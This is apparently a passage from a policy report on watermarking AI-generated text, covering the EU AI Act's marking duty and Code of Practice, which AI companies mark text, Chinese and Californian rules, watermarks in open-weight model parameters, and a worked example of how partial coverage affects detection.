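A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

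Whether that is enough depends on how many users would leave. In the two-company example, a fine of 3% is worth about 3 million users, much less than the 11 million that A gains by not marking. If fewer than about 7 million users would switch, the fine would outweigh the gain. Regulators could also fine the same company again. Perhaps more important than the fine, users who dislike watermarks would have fewer alternatives if every large chatbot sold in Europe carried one.

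The Act exempts AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input, along with some uses in law enforcement. So a program that only corrects a student's spelling doesn't have to mark the result, but one that writes the essay does. Cases between those two are hard to classify for the same reason that "AI-generated" is hard to define. Anthropic marks whatever words Claude chooses without trying to classify each case, so a Claude watermark doesn't show that the law required one.

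The duty to mark AI-generated text falls on the company that provides the AI system, not the person who uses it. Under a separate rule, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility, according to the European Commission. A newspaper with an editor can usually rely on that exception. Neither rule requires students to tell their teachers that they used AI.

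### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't say how to mark a text. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and published on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate to authorities in different countries, which will each assess them separately.

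The Code requires two layers of marking, a signed record and an invisible watermark, for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. Plain text needs only the watermark because it cannot carry a signed record. The requirement applies to texts of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, although the Code states that a watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long texts.

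The limit makes technical sense, but it excludes much of the text that platforms want to check. The human-written Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test averaged 80 words, so an AI imitation of one would usually need no mark. Most social media comments wouldn't need one either. A spammer can therefore use a compliant chatbot to write 10,000 short reviews and post them all unmarked.

Logs are optional under the Code, and a company can't rely on them alone. A company that keeps logs must limit them to the model's output, give users some control over storage, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Because the logs can't include prompts, a system built under the Code can't follow Krishna and colleagues' proposal to store each prompt with its answer, and its logs can't show whether a passage first appeared in the user's prompt.

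The Code requires companies to offer a free way to check for their marks, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions get free access with no limit on volume. A university that gained access could check a million essays for free, compared with $376,000 for Pangram at standard prices, but it would have to use each company's detector separately.

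The general public must normally be able to use the detector too. The Code allows an exception for watermarks in plain text, because the detection results may be misleading. Companies can restrict those detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods exist, and the Code sets no date for ending the restriction.

Anyone who checks a text can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with the time and a hash of the text they submitted. A student accused on the basis of a watermark could use it to confirm that the company's detector produced that result for their exact essay, not an altered version. The signed copy wouldn't let anyone outside the company repeat the calculation.

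The Code also covers what it calls forensic detection, in which a company tries to recognise its own model's output after somebody has removed the mark. This is optional because the drafters didn't think the methods were mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Pangram's good results don't contradict that judgement, because a general detector only has to distinguish AI writing from human writing, while a forensic one also has to identify whose model produced it.

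None of this guarantees a particular detection rate. Tech Policy Press notes that no common benchmarks exist yet, so companies will rely on their own tests at first. OpenAI's watermark misses a fifth of unedited 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate. Without a common benchmark, it is hard to say whether that satisfies the law or how a regulator would compare it with a competitor's figure.

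### Which companies mark text

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and the European Commission's list had grown to 266 by 18 November. Only 103 of them signed the part for providers, and many of those don't make language models. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council are both on it. The number of signatures says little about how much AI text carries a mark, which depends mostly on a handful of large companies:

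| Company | Signed as a provider | Text marking | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Yes | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers everywhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Yes | Gemini chatbots, since 2024 | Verified experts, under the Code |
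| Mistral | Yes | Own watermark, described on 2 December 2026 | Verified experts, under the Code |
| Meta | Yes | Committed to it by signing | Verified experts, under the Code |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No commitment under the Code | No commitment under the Code |

For Google, Mistral and Meta, the last column gives the minimum that the Code requires and not a service whose quality anyone has tested.

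Anthropic has gone furthest in watermarking text. In August it said that future Claude models would carry a watermark. It now lists 19 models that do, including several older ones, and the mark is also present when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic gives EU law as its reason for watermarking, but it said in August that it was marking text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It also said it would keep looking at other approaches. If it finds a way to limit the watermark by region, Claude's text outside Europe could lose it.

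OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 5 October that it would start watermarking text for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, but that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", as Rijo reports. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models through its API can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. In early November, TIMEWELL (2026), a company's explainer on watermarking, still described the European launch as "rolling out".

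The API setting leaves a large gap. Someone who sells an essay-writing app in the United States has no reason to turn the watermark on, since customers are paying for essays that pass as their own. In the EU, the app's maker would be legally required to mark its output, but a small app is much harder for regulators to find than ChatGPT. The Code encourages companies to build watermarks into their models to help small app makers, but doesn't require it.

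Both companies restrict only the text detector. OpenAI has a website where anyone can check an image or audio file for its marks, and Anthropic offers a free checker for the signed records in files Claude made. The Code permits restricting the text detector, and a detector that catches 17% of passages after moderate editing could easily mislead the public. But the restriction also suits a company that doesn't want to help teachers identify students who use its product.

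Mistral, a French company, described its watermark on the day the transition period ended. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta attaches signed metadata to synthetic images and other media, but this doesn't mark plain text. Meta also committed to watermarking text by signing the provider section, but that isn't evidence that its chatbot already does so.

xAI, whose chatbot is Grok, isn't on the Commission's list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers. They must still obey Article 50(2) when they offer an AI system in the EU. TIMEWELL names Grok, along with ChatGPT, as slower than others to watermark text.

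### China and California

China was the first country to regulate the marking of AI-generated text. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require chatbots and writing services to show a visible notice, for example at the beginning or end of the text or next to it on the screen. Files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

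A visible notice is the easiest mark to check, because it needs no key or statistics. It is also the easiest to remove, since anyone can delete the line. Metadata is lost when the text is copied into another document. China addresses this by forbidding people to maliciously delete or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Users may ask for text without the visible notice, but the service must then explain that they have a duty to label it, and keep a record for at least six months.

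Chinese platforms must check content for the labels when people upload it. If the metadata contains one, the platform tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader says that AI made it, the platform tells readers that it may be AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected. It is sensible to vary the notice with the strength of the evidence, though the last category presumably relies on something like a style detector, which would make the usual errors.

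California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for checking them. It doesn't cover plain text. Legislators moved the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rule. A company that breaks the law can owe $5,000 per violation per day.

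The laws lead to quite different results for the same 800-word essay:

| | Must the chatbot's maker mark it? | What survives copying and pasting? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, invisibly, in the choice of words | The watermark |
| China | Yes, with a visible notice, plus metadata if it is a file | The notice, unless somebody deletes it |
| California | No | Nothing |

Most of the leading American companies are based in California, but the European law has led them to watermark text. A law in one large market can affect the rest of the world, as it has with Claude, though so far it mostly hasn't with ChatGPT.

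### Models that anyone can run

All of these rules depend on companies that run a model for their users. With an open-weight model, users can download the parameters and run the model themselves. The watermarks described so far are in the program that picks each word from the model's probabilities, not in the parameters, so anyone who runs the model can choose a program without a watermark.

Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software for Hugging Face, the site where most people get open-weight models. This makes watermarking available for the roughly 150,000 derivative language models that *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* counts there. Each user decides whether to switch it on, and those who want to pass off the text as their own won't. The paper's statement that watermarking is "now occurring" for these models is therefore too strong. OpenAI also plans to make textGrain open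 source, and users will be able to leave it off too.

The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50. So a company that builds a chatbot for Europeans on an open-weight model has to mark the chatbot's text. A student who runs the same model on a laptop to write an essay does not, because the student is not offering a system to anyone. Under the Code, signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough.

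In 2024, Christ, Gunn and colleagues published a way to put a watermark in a model's parameters, which they describe as the first such scheme for open-source language models. A model's last layer gives every token a score, which the model then converts into a probability. The developer adds a small secret number to each token's score and stores the change in the model's parameters, so it is there whatever program the user runs.

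If the secret number in the earlier weather sentence is 0.2 for "overcast" and "cloudy" and −0.2 for "grey" and "gloomy", the probability of "overcast" rises from 30% to 38%. A reader wouldn't notice, but the model will favour the same tokens in everything it writes. To check a text, the developer adds up the secret numbers of its tokens. The sum should be close to that of ordinary writing unless the marked model wrote the text.

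A user who wants to remove the mark doesn't know which numbers to subtract. Adding random numbers doesn't help much, because on average they don't cancel the secret ones. To hide the mark, the random numbers have to be large enough to outweigh the model's real preferences, which ruins the writing. In the researchers' experiments, this attack reduced the detection rate to 50% only when the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

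Christ and colleagues prove that nobody can remove the watermark without damaging the text, but the proof depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows. If the developer ever released an unmarked version of the same model, subtracting one from the other would reveal the numbers added for the watermark. The scheme also resembles using a single green list for all text. Outsiders can learn such a list by studying enough output, and anyone who has the model can generate as much output as they like. Further training on ordinary text might also weaken the watermark.

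Even a watermark that survived all this wouldn't stop people from rewording the text with a second model. It would also be absent from the models people have already downloaded, which will keep working indefinitely. The developer would also have to choose to add it. An open-weight developer that added a permanent watermark would face the same problem OpenAI did in 2024, and its users could switch even more easily.

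### Does partial coverage help?

Supporters and critics of watermarks are both partly right. Supporters can argue that marking most AI text is better than marking none, since most users paste the output of whatever chatbot is at hand. Critics answer that anyone with something to hide will use a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text, and that readers will then trust unmarked text more than they should.

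Suppose people submit a million texts to a platform, and AI wrote 100,000 of them. Of these, 60,000 come unchanged from chatbots that mark their text, 20,000 come from such chatbots but someone reworded them, and 20,000 come from models that don't mark their text. A check for the mark catches 90% of the unchanged marked texts and 10% of the reworded ones. For simplicity, we assume it never flags a human text.

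| | AI texts caught | AI texts not caught | AI share of texts with no detected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermarks | 0 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Watermarks, nobody reacts | 56,000 | 44,000 | 4.7% |
| Half of the people who pasted switch to unmarked models | 29,000 | 71,000 | 7.3% |

If nobody reacts to the check, it finds more than half of the AI texts, and a missing mark is some evidence that a person wrote a text. After 30,000 people have switched, the platform still catches 29,000 texts that it would otherwise have to find by style alone. The determined users aren't an additional loss, since a platform without watermarks wouldn't have caught them this way either.

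The critics' second point depends on how people read a negative result. In the last row, a text without a mark has a 7.3% chance of being AI-generated, only slightly below the 10% for an unchecked text. An editor who takes "no watermark found" to mean "a person wrote this" would be making a serious mistake, and it gets worse over time because the people who switch are those who care most about not being caught. Of the 71,000 texts that escape detection in the last row, 50,000 come from unmarked models and 18,000 from people who reworded them.

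A platform can avoid this by running a style detector on all unmarked text. That text contains a larger share of disguised writing than the original million, so the detector's published catch rate will be too optimistic for it. But open-weight chatbots also have an assistant's writing habits, which remain when the watermark is left out.

The main uncertainty is how many people would switch chatbots because of a watermark. OpenAI's survey asked about a hypothetical one. Since October, Claude's text has carried a watermark in the United States, while ChatGPT's by default has not. The two companies' subscriber figures would therefore be better evidence than any survey, although many other things affect which chatbot people choose.

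Uneven coverage is also unfair, because whether a text carries a watermark depends on which model the writer used. Suppose two American students each write an essay in Spanish and have a chatbot translate it, one using Claude and the other ChatGPT. Their university allows this for one course and forbids it for another. With access to both detectors, the university could find a watermark in the first essay and none in the second, although the students did the same thing. A third student, who had an open-weight model write the whole essay, would have no watermark either and would look more honest than the first.
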